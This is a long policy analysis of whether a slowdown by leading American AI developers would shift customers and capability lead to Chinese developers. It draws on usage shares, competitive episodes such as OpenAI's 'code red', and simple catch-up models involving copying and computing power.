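Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three, all American, processed 19 trillion. This comparison leaves out the 80 trillion tokens processed by lower-ranked models, but the six Chinese models still processed more than half of OpenRouter's 210 trillion total that week.

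American companies also use Chinese models heavily. In July, these models handled about 60 percent of the tokens that American companies bought on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Most of the money went to closed models, which customers cannot download. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 78 percent of tokens in late November, while closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending. In Menlo's figures, as 岳 reports them, a million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open-weight model and $0.70 from a closed one. Open-weight models had 19 percent of American companies' tokens and 4 percent of their spending, about what one would expect from those prices.

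Neither share measures the sales American developers have lost. Suppose a company sends a million tokens to Kimi. If it would otherwise have paid an American developer $0.70 for them, the developer has lost more than five times what the company paid for Kimi. If the work wasn't worth $0.70 to the company, the developer has lost nothing. Chinese models process about 17 percent of American companies' tokens, assuming the Chinese share of open-weight use matches the Chinese share of open-weight spending. So at average prices, they have displaced at most about 17 percent of what American developers could have sold. The real figure is probably much lower, because cheap tokens encourage more use and routine work would often have gone to a cheap American model.

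OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It attracts customers who want to compare models, and it doesn't capture purchases made directly from a developer or through a large cloud provider. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund 2026) estimates the company's annualised revenue at $140 million in July. If OpenRouter still takes a fee of about 5 percent, customers were spending nearly $3 billion a year through it, less than 2 percent of Menlo's total.

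The growth in open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage matters more than the size of that share at any one time. Tunguz (2025) concluded from OpenRouter's 2025 data that even very large price differences did not fully shift demand. Open-weight models had 31 percent of tokens at the start of December 2025, and their share more than doubled within a year. They were already cheap, so price alone can't explain the change. OpenRouter attributes the growth to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If Chinese models came closer to American ones in quality during a slowdown, more customers would probably switch.

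### Coding tools

Coding is the largest business use of AI, worth $34 billion a year in Menlo's estimate. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies have 70 percent of the market. Menlo's numbers are similar, with $24 billion going to coding agents from the AI developers and $10 billion to everyone else. Chinese companies could have at most a small share of direct sales, because the $10 billion also covers American tools such as Cursor.

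Yet revenue figures can hide Chinese competition, as Cursor's do. In March it launched Composer 2, which was built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The article also names Airbnb and DoorDash as users of Chinese models. A programmer who uses Composer 2 pays an American company, so the sale counts as American even though OpenAI and Anthropic have lost work they might have had.

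Companies like Cursor could respond to a delay faster than other customers, since they already use several models and can switch the one behind a product without asking users. But they have good reason to wait if the American model is much better. According to Menlo, agents' use of OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, evidently because customers wanted a more capable model. A two-month delay would postpone such a gain in sales, but few of those sales would go to Chinese developers unless they had a comparable model.

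### Downloaded models

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models by most counts. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. The size of the lead depends on the method:

- Hugging Face (2026), the main host for such models, gives Chinese models 41 percent of downloads over the past year.
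- Researchers at Stanford gave them 17.1 percent, against 15.8 percent for American models, in the year to August 2025. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes their study.

The two counts cover different periods and may also treat models without a clear home country differently. According to Hugging Face, such models account for about half of all downloads.

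None of these counts measures use. An automated test might download Qwen a thousand times without ever sending the model a prompt, while a bank might download it once and run it a million times a day. The bank's use would not appear in OpenRouter's figures, and its spending would show up as a bill for chips or electricity. So American and European companies use an unknown amount of Chinese AI that no survey or payment record captures properly.

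Many downloads are also of models too small to replace Claude or ChatGPT. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

A download often earns the Chinese developer nothing. If an American business leaves OpenAI and rents chips from Amazon to run Moonshot's Kimi, most of the money goes to Amazon. OpenAI loses a sale, but Moonshot gains little except influence and perhaps future customers. This is less alarming than the download figures suggest for critics who worry about Chinese revenue, but more so for those who worry about Chinese standards or about hidden faults in the models that American companies depend on.

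This route may narrow, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models closed. Those developers would then collect the revenue themselves, but customers would have to send them data, which many Western companies refuse to do.

### Governments and armies

Chinese and American AI products compete least for government buyers. Texas banned DeepSeek from state employees' official devices in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government systems soon afterwards. In December 2025, Congress passed a defense act requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. If an American developer delayed a model, an American agency would wait or turn to another American developer.

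China's armed forces buy from Chinese companies. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of uncrewed vehicles and for cyberattacks. American developers could not have won those contracts, so they wouldn't lose any because of a delay.

Governments outside the United States and China can choose between the two countries' AI products. An agency that wants to keep sensitive data in its own building can run an open-weight model there, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. France's armed forces have instead chosen Mistral, a French company.

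### Where the customers are

**United States.** Most of the spending figures above come from American businesses. No general law stops them from using Chinese models, and a company that runs one on American computers doesn't have to send its data to China. Distrust still deters some businesses, especially banks and companies with government contracts. But Fortune reports that some businesses like open weights because they get more control over the model and more assurance that nobody will use their data to train a competing product.

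American developers sell very little in China. OpenAI and Anthropic bar users there, and China requires companies to register a chatbot with regulators before offering it to the public. Anthropic has gone further than its competitors. Since September 2025, it has also refused companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, according to Chhabra's testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). A German factory with a Chinese parent can't buy Claude even if its data never leaves Germany. A slowdown wouldn't lose Anthropic any sales to these customers, since it already refuses them. Because American developers sell so little in China, Chinese companies' sales there are poor evidence of how much business they could take from a signatory.

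Data protection law is a bigger obstacle to Chinese apps in Europe than in the United States. Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because it wasn't satisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Italian businesses could still download DeepSeek's model and run it in Italy. Some European buyers also want to depend less on American suppliers, so they might choose Mistral over a Chinese or American supplier.

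Chinese developers probably have their best chance of taking business in Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia, because many customers there can't afford American prices and fewer governments restrict Chinese technology. Microsoft, which competes for these customers, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies are trying to keep up on price. OpenAI, for example, offered Indian users a free year of a cheap ChatGPT plan from November 2025. Reliable revenue figures are scarce, and a region with many users can still bring in little money.

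### How much business could a signatory lose?

The table gives rough judgements for two cases in which all the leading American developers take part. In the short delay, they release new models about two months late. In the long pause, they release no better models for a year while Chinese models keep improving.

| Customers | Short delay | Long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers outside China | Very little | Some, especially in poorer countries |
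| Large companies with contracts | Very little | Moderate |
| Buyers of routine work by the token | Some, in a shift already under way | A lot |
| Users of coding tools | Little | A lot if Chinese models catch up |
| Businesses that run their own models | Little, since most already use open weights | Moderate |
| American government and military | Almost none | Almost none |
| Customers in China | Almost none | Almost none |

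American developers would lose a smaller share of their revenue than of their tokens. Suppose a delay moved another 10 percent of their tokens to Chinese models, and those tokens were for routine work and sold for half the developers' average price. The developers would then lose 5 percent of their token revenue. Companies growing as fast as Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb that loss, although their investors might not like it.

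The long pause is much harder to judge, because customers' current habits depend on American models being better. A company that uses Kimi for summaries and Claude for difficult programming has already set up both. If Kimi became just as good at programming, that company could switch its programming work within days. The free-rider objection is therefore weak against short delays but much stronger against a pause long enough for Chinese developers to catch up.

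Some of the lost business would go to companies that are neither American nor Chinese. Mistral is the most important of these, though it seems small in the United States. In Menlo's figures, Chinese models and Meta's Llama account for 96 percent of American companies' spending on open-weight models, which leaves at most 4 percent for Mistral and everyone else. Mistral could gain more in Europe, where governments and companies have political reasons to choose it. Losing a customer to Mistral would hurt a signatory as much as losing one to DeepSeek, but it would not benefit China.

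## Are American AI firms racing mainly against each other?

The leading American AI developers seem to race mainly against each other. In most well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 where one of them changed its plans because of a rival, the rival was American. The main exception is DeepSeek, which alarmed OpenAI in early 2025.

A company is racing a particular rival if it would have acted differently without that rival. Because of the rival, it might bring a release forward, cut a price, loosen a safety rule or pay more to keep a researcher. The best evidence is an internal document, or an account from someone involved, that gives the rival as the reason. The timing of a company's action is much weaker evidence on its own.

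### Releases close together

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February 2026. The close timing suggests, but does not prove, that each company was responding to the others.

But releases are now so frequent that many would fall close together by chance. Suppose five developers each release six models a year on random dates. Each developer then faces 24 rival releases a year, and any given release has about a 37 percent chance of falling within three days of at least one of them. Companies also share reasons to choose the same weeks, such as conferences and the end of the year. Release dates are therefore weak evidence that companies are racing each other, unless someone explains how a company chose them.

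### OpenAI's code red

Sam Altman responded to Google's Gemini 3 by telling OpenAI's staff on 1 December 2025 that improving ChatGPT was a "code red", according to Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google’s Gemini 3?* Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with his memo, reports that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising, which OpenAI was counting on for revenue. Goldman (2025) reports that he also promised a model within a week that would beat Gemini 3.

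The memo may not have changed GPT-5.2's release date. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the date was not directly related to the code red. She said the model had been in the works for months, although the extra resources had helped. That is believable, because training a frontier model takes longer than ten days. So Google's release changed OpenAI's priorities, but the memo is not evidence that OpenAI cut safety testing.

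Google had declared its own code red after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's earlier code reds responded to threats that included Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek, according to Kahn and colleagues. Windows Central reports that Altman expects to declare one or two a year for a long time, to make sure "that we win in our space".

### Researchers and money

Competition for researchers is even more domestic. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Goldman writes that dozens of researchers left OpenAI for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief. After Meta hired several of them in June 2025, OpenAI's research chief told staff that the company was reviewing its pay, according to a message Wired obtained. The documented bidding is mostly among American companies, though Chinese companies sometimes compete for the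 same people. Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

A safety agreement wouldn't stop AI developers from bidding for each other's staff. Adding a promise not to hire from each other would be legally risky, because the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over such promises in 2010.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete for investors too. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argues that whichever company goes public first will have an advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. That gives each a reason to hurry, but it doesn't prove that either chose its timetable in response to the other's.

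### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI was preparing for a less careful rival. An announced adjustment would be evidence that OpenAI had actually weakened its safeguards in response to one.

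GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason for changing its rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this competition as a collective action problem. Anthropic fears a situation in which one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, but it admits in the policy that this "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its rule because of what it expected competitors to do.

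The July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, contains three promises that depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or would dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
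| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises refers to nationality. One careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model could release Anthropic from the promise to match careful competitors. But if Chinese developers were too far behind to build such a model soon, an agreement among American companies alone could bring that promise into force.

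Competition influences AI companies, but they also sometimes hold back while their competitors carry on. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier.

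### The response to DeepSeek

The best evidence of a race with China comes from the days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote, "We will pull up some releases," according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. OpenAI released a new model, o3-mini, a few days later.

Altman evidently wanted to move faster because of DeepSeek, but the release of o3-mini doesn't prove that OpenAI did. OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* adds that on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had said it was about two weeks away.

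OpenAI's policy on open-weight models is a better example. Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different approach, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, and Altman said Chinese competition was one reason. He also confirmed that DeepSeek had caused a code red, according to Windows Central. Chinese competition therefore affected what OpenAI released, though its effect on the timing of OpenAI's best models is uncertain.

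The reasons for price cuts are harder to identify. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025, and in November Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 two-thirds below the previous Opus. Each company may have been responding to cheap Chinese models, to Google, or to lower running costs. Chinese models are most competitive in routine work, but both cuts were to advanced models, so American rivals or falling costs seem slightly more likely explanations.

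### Does talk about China guide decisions?

Thompson often hears a version of the foreign free-rider objection in the AI industry (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). People have told Thompson that they aren't experts on China and then used the objection to defend American strategy. This is one journalist's experience, but it suggests that many people repeat the argument without checking it.

Companies also cite competition from China to support requests that would help them anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't use copyrighted works. Permission to use those works would have helped OpenAI against authors and publishers even if China had no AI industry.

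Companies' statements to investors are only slightly more informative. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, and that competitors could copy its models and sell the results more cheaply. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly because investors can sue over an omission, so the warnings reveal little about which risks worry Anthropic most.

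The same filing describes a risk closer to Anthropic's main business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to automate AI research. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The claim about slowing down now looks too strong, because Anthropic delayed its next model alone a month later, though it may still hold for longer delays.

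A statement about China can be both sincere and useful for lobbying. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Amodei sincerely believes democracies must lead in AI, although Chinese readers often look for a hidden motive. Anthropic has also acted on this belief by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, which it estimated would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Concern about China therefore guides some of its decisions, though these are about whom to sell to rather than how fast to work.

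A better test is whether a company's speed follows events in China. A company driven by fear of China should feel able to slow down when tighter chip controls hold Chinese developers back, and should hurry when a strong Chinese model appears. If domestic competition matters more, the company will keep reacting to Google or OpenAI whatever happens in China. The American rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, offers a chance to check. Launch memos and board minutes would be even more useful, and some could become public if *Buist* reaches discovery. If a company mentions China in its lobbying papers but never when discussing release dates, it is probably doing so to influence policymakers in Washington.

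### Pressure among Chinese developers

Some Chinese developers describe their position much as Americans do. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. In September 2026 he wrote that AI would probably match his work within six months to a year. He saw no point in slacking off or sabotaging the training of new models, because "other companies' models would develop all the same". He felt he had no choice but to join what he called a "cruel arms race".

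Liu doesn't name the other companies in the passage that Zhang translates, so they could be Chinese, American or both. Elsewhere in the post he writes that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and that he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. Readers in Chinese technology forums mostly supported him. DeepSeek hasn't endorsed the post or asked him to remove it, so the post is evidence of one engineer's motives rather than of company policy.

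His account differs from an earlier one in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, where a speaker described a company with no commercial goals or pressure, which could therefore publish as much as it liked. The two are compatible, because a company that doesn't need revenue can still employ people who fear being overtaken. A reporter interviewed by Columbia Journalism Review rejects the stereotype that every Chinese technology business acts mainly to compete with America. She found DeepSeek's researchers eagerly discussing technical problems with people at American companies.

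Chinese companies also put pressure on each other. After DeepSeek launched a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut some of its prices by as much as 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. These companies would have reason to keep improving their models during an American slowdown even if none of them cared about catching OpenAI.

### If the pressure is mostly domestic

If American AI companies are racing mainly against each other, an agreement among a few of them could remove most of the pressure on each one without binding anyone in China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose $1 billion by delaying a model alone, $850 million of it to American competitors and $150 million to Chinese ones. If the American competitors delayed too, it would lose nothing to them, but its losses to Chinese companies would rise to perhaps $300 million. A company that values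 the extra safety work at $500 million would refuse to delay alone but would delay with the others. If the joint delay sent $600 million to Chinese companies instead, it would refuse to delay at all.

But this explains only why American companies hurry. It doesn't show that they could slow down without losing their lead over China. If a company slows down, Chinese developers can catch up with it whether it had been racing Google or DeepSeek.

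American firms may also feel pressure mainly from each other only because Chinese developers are usually behind. When DeepSeek seemed to have caught up in January 2025, OpenAI reacted within days. If an agreement slowed American firms long enough for Chinese developers to get that close again, the pressure it had removed could return from abroad.

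## How much of the American lead would a slowdown cost?

A brief slowdown would probably shorten American AI developers' lead over China by days or weeks, while a year-long pause could eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on how far ahead they are, how much research they give up, and how much of China's progress comes from copying them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and looks for the American model that a Chinese one most resembles. Its most detailed recent comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model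 from Z.ai, a Beijing company.

Britain's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with closed ones only on cyberattacks, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The writer Dan Wang judges the leading laboratories more generally in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
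| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

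The gap is smaller for some abilities than for others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. UK AISI thinks the gap in cyberattack ability has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it was for most of 2025, and has broadly held steady since July.

Stanford University's well-known AI Index contradicts all of these estimates. According to Business Today (2026), it said the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the test is too easy. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93 percent. On a private CAISI test, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2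 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. Private tests are better evidence because developers can't train their models on the questions.

A large difference in scores can also reflect a lead of only a few months. The two governments' institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July, and it scored 32 percent while the top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That is compatible with UK AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lead, because American models had improved unusually fast in the spring.

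The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that estimates in months also depend on how the researcher handles the time between releases. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind if the researcher compares it with the January model, two months behind if they compare it with the May model, and four months behind if they draw a straight line between the two American scores, which reaches 110 in March.

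A foreign model can also match one American model without catching the leader. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level within 93 days. On a separate index, Kimi was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

### Do unreleased models change the picture?

These comparisons mostly use released models, but American developers have stronger ones that they use internally. Anthropic's chief science officer shared some of the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

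*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. Its best unreleased models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. So by September Anthropic had a better model than any it had released by early December. If Chinese developers released their best models immediately, a comparison of released models would understate Anthropic's lead by at least two months. But some Chinese developers also hold models back, so the understatement may be smaller.

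Whether the lead shrinks depends partly on what American developers delay. If they continue their research but release models later, released Chinese models would appear closer in capability to released American ones. The American research lead would stay the same or grow, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for a new model to copy. If American developers slow their research, they would lose some of their research lead.

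### How fast would a lead run out?

As a simple model, suppose the leader is *g* months ahead, counted in months of progress at normal speed. The leader slows to speed *u*, where 1 is normal, while the follower moves at speed *v*. The follower gains *v* − *u* months of progress each month and catches up after *g*/(*v* − *u*) months. If *v* is no greater than *u*, the follower never catches up.

If, hypothetically, the leader is six months ahead and slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up after 6/(1 − 0.5), or 12 months.

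Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. That half slows when the leader does, so the follower's speed falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The follower then needs 6/(0.75 − 0.5), or 24 months, to catch up.

More generally, if the follower normally moves at speed 1 and a share *c* of its progress comes from copying, a lead lasts *g*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)) months. For a six-month lead, this gives:

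| Leader's speed | No copying | Half from copying | Four-fifths from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months | 120 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
| Full pause | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |

A temporary slowdown removes only part of the lead. If the leader works at half speed for four months, it makes two months less progress. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, the follower makes one month less progress, so the lead shrinks by one month.

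The formula overstates the lead at first, because the follower can still copy what the leader did before it slowed down. If copying gets harder as the follower gets closer, the lead shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if the leader starts six months ahead and slows to half speed, and half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the lead would be about two months after a year, while the formula gives three. It would keep shrinking but never quite disappear. In a full pause, the lead would run out after about eight months, instead of the 12 the formula gives.

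### Why Forethought thinks pacing is affordable

In October 2026 Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that America has room to slow down because its main advantage is computing power. Parrack calls this slowdown "pacing" and defines it as running research below top speed while continuing to sell and use AI, so the argument doesn't cover delayed releases. A company could pace itself by limiting the computing power it uses for research.

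The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but a single American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The national figure is a poor guide to any one laboratory's computing power because much of the world's computing power goes to serving cloud customers or recommending posts and videos. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

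More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally good. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the estimate roughly assumes a laboratory needs four times the computing power to double its speed. If the national advantage were seven to one, as Dan Wang believes, and each laboratory's advantage fell in proportion, the same rule would make American research about 1.6 times as fast.

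If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, an American laboratory could slow to just over half speed and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart. It could spend the remaining computing power on safety and security.

Parrack also thinks America would keep a large advantage even if the two countries' models became equally good, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half of its computing power into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5) for running AI in businesses and the armed forces.

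The main difficulty is that Chinese developers have kept up better than one would expect from the estimate of research speed. If they had worked at little more than half the American speed since 2023, they should have kept falling further behind. Yet Epoch puts the average gap over that period at only seven months, and the gap in cyberattack ability has narrowed.

One explanation is that copying makes up most of the difference. Chinese developers would then get about 53 percent of their speed from their own research and about 47 percent from American work. Another is that extra computing power speeds up research less than Parrack thinks. A third is that the American advantage in computing power used to be smaller, which would fit Dan Wang's report that it is still growing.

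If copying is the explanation, American companies could slow down and keep their lead for long only if they also prevented much of the copying. Under the figures above, if American developers slowed to half their normal speed, Chinese developers would move at about three-quarters of theirs, and a six-month lead would last about two years. If American companies stopped the copying entirely, Chinese developers would move at about 53 percent of normal speed, and the lead would last for many years.

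### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections to the argument from computing power.

China's government could pool its companies' chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power, America has 9, and a leading American laboratory has 15 percent of the American total, or 1.35 units. If China used every chip for one project, the American laboratory would have 1.35 times as much computing power as that project, and its research would be about 1.2 times as fast. But China would have no chips left to run AI for its businesses or armed forces. American developers could respond by pooling some of their own research, and the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives joint ventures some protection from antitrust suits.

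**Export controls could fail.** If China tripled its computing power, the 3.5-to-1 advantage of an American laboratory would fall to less than 1.2 to 1, and its research would be less than 10 percent faster than a Chinese laboratory's. An agreement to work at half speed could then greatly reduce the American lead. But companies need time to buy chips and build data centres, so American officials might notice the change before Chinese developers could make full use of it. An agreement could also let signatories speed up again if Chinese computing power reached a certain level.

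**America could lose the lead by accident.** *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, who warns of losing "a lead that is never recoverable". The country with the best AI could use it to build better AI, and so improve faster than its rivals.

This objection is strongest if AI takes over most AI research. An American laboratory that does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one when their models are equally capable could recover from a small Chinese lead, but not if the better Chinese model made Chinese research three times as fast as it would be with the American model. American developers also can't be sure what Chinese developers have kept secret, so a measured lead of six months might really be three, and it would be unwise to plan a slowdown that uses up five.

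### What lets Chinese developers catch up?

**Distillation.** A Chinese company can't distil a model it can't use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to distil and less to steal. Dan Wang also credits distillation with helping Chinese developers stay close to American ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much of their progress depends on it, so the figure of one half in the model above could be far too high or too low.

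A company that distils another company's model still needs chips to train its own, and it can't learn much about unreleased models through distillation.

Someone who stole a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would still need chips to run the model and would not automatically know how to build the next one. Stolen methods might be more valuable in the long run, because a competitor could use them to improve every later model.

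Parrack says that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government. A slowdown that improved security could therefore save more of the lead than it used up. In an invented example, a company with a six-month lead and a 30 percent chance of losing all of it to theft would keep 4.2 months on average. If it gave up one month to improve security and cut the risk to 10 percent, it would keep 90 percent of five months, or 4.5 months on average.

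**Access to chips.** Dan Wang says Chinese laboratories rent and smuggle chips because American controls prevent them from buying enough. Beijing also wants them to use Chinese chips, which Wang thinks are at least ten years from competing with the best American ones. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This should make renting harder if officials enforce it well. The gap may not change for some months, because Chinese developers will still be releasing models they trained before the rule.

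If the rule halved a Chinese laboratory's computing power, its own research would slow to about 71 percent of normal speed under the square-root rule. If the other half of its progress came from copying, American developers could also slow to about 71 percent and lose none of their lead.

More efficient training methods let a company build a stronger model with the same chips. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that such improvements account for 60 to 80 percent of AI progress. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks they account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the best available at the time.

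About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly three months if they ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed. A well-funded Chinese company might be able to rent or assemble a cluster that large. If so, a lack of chips may not prevent it from training a model like Anthropic's once it knows the methods.

This worries backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) because proposals for international agreements often rely on monitoring large computer clusters. A reply to that post points out that Kaplan's claim covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

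Stolen methods may also work less well for a company with fewer chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. But a Chinese company that could manage 10²⁵ operations would get the larger benefit.

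Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments and create training data. Chip controls may therefore do more to stop Chinese developers from finding new methods than from using ones they already know. That makes preventing theft especially important during a slowdown, and makes Parrack's argument more convincing if American companies can keep their methods secret.

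### What would the current delays cost?

Anthropic's six-week training delay will reduce the American lead very little. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in reaching dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delay to dangerous capabilities is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic is continuing its other research and can still improve models that have finished pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Most of the improvement must have come from later training.

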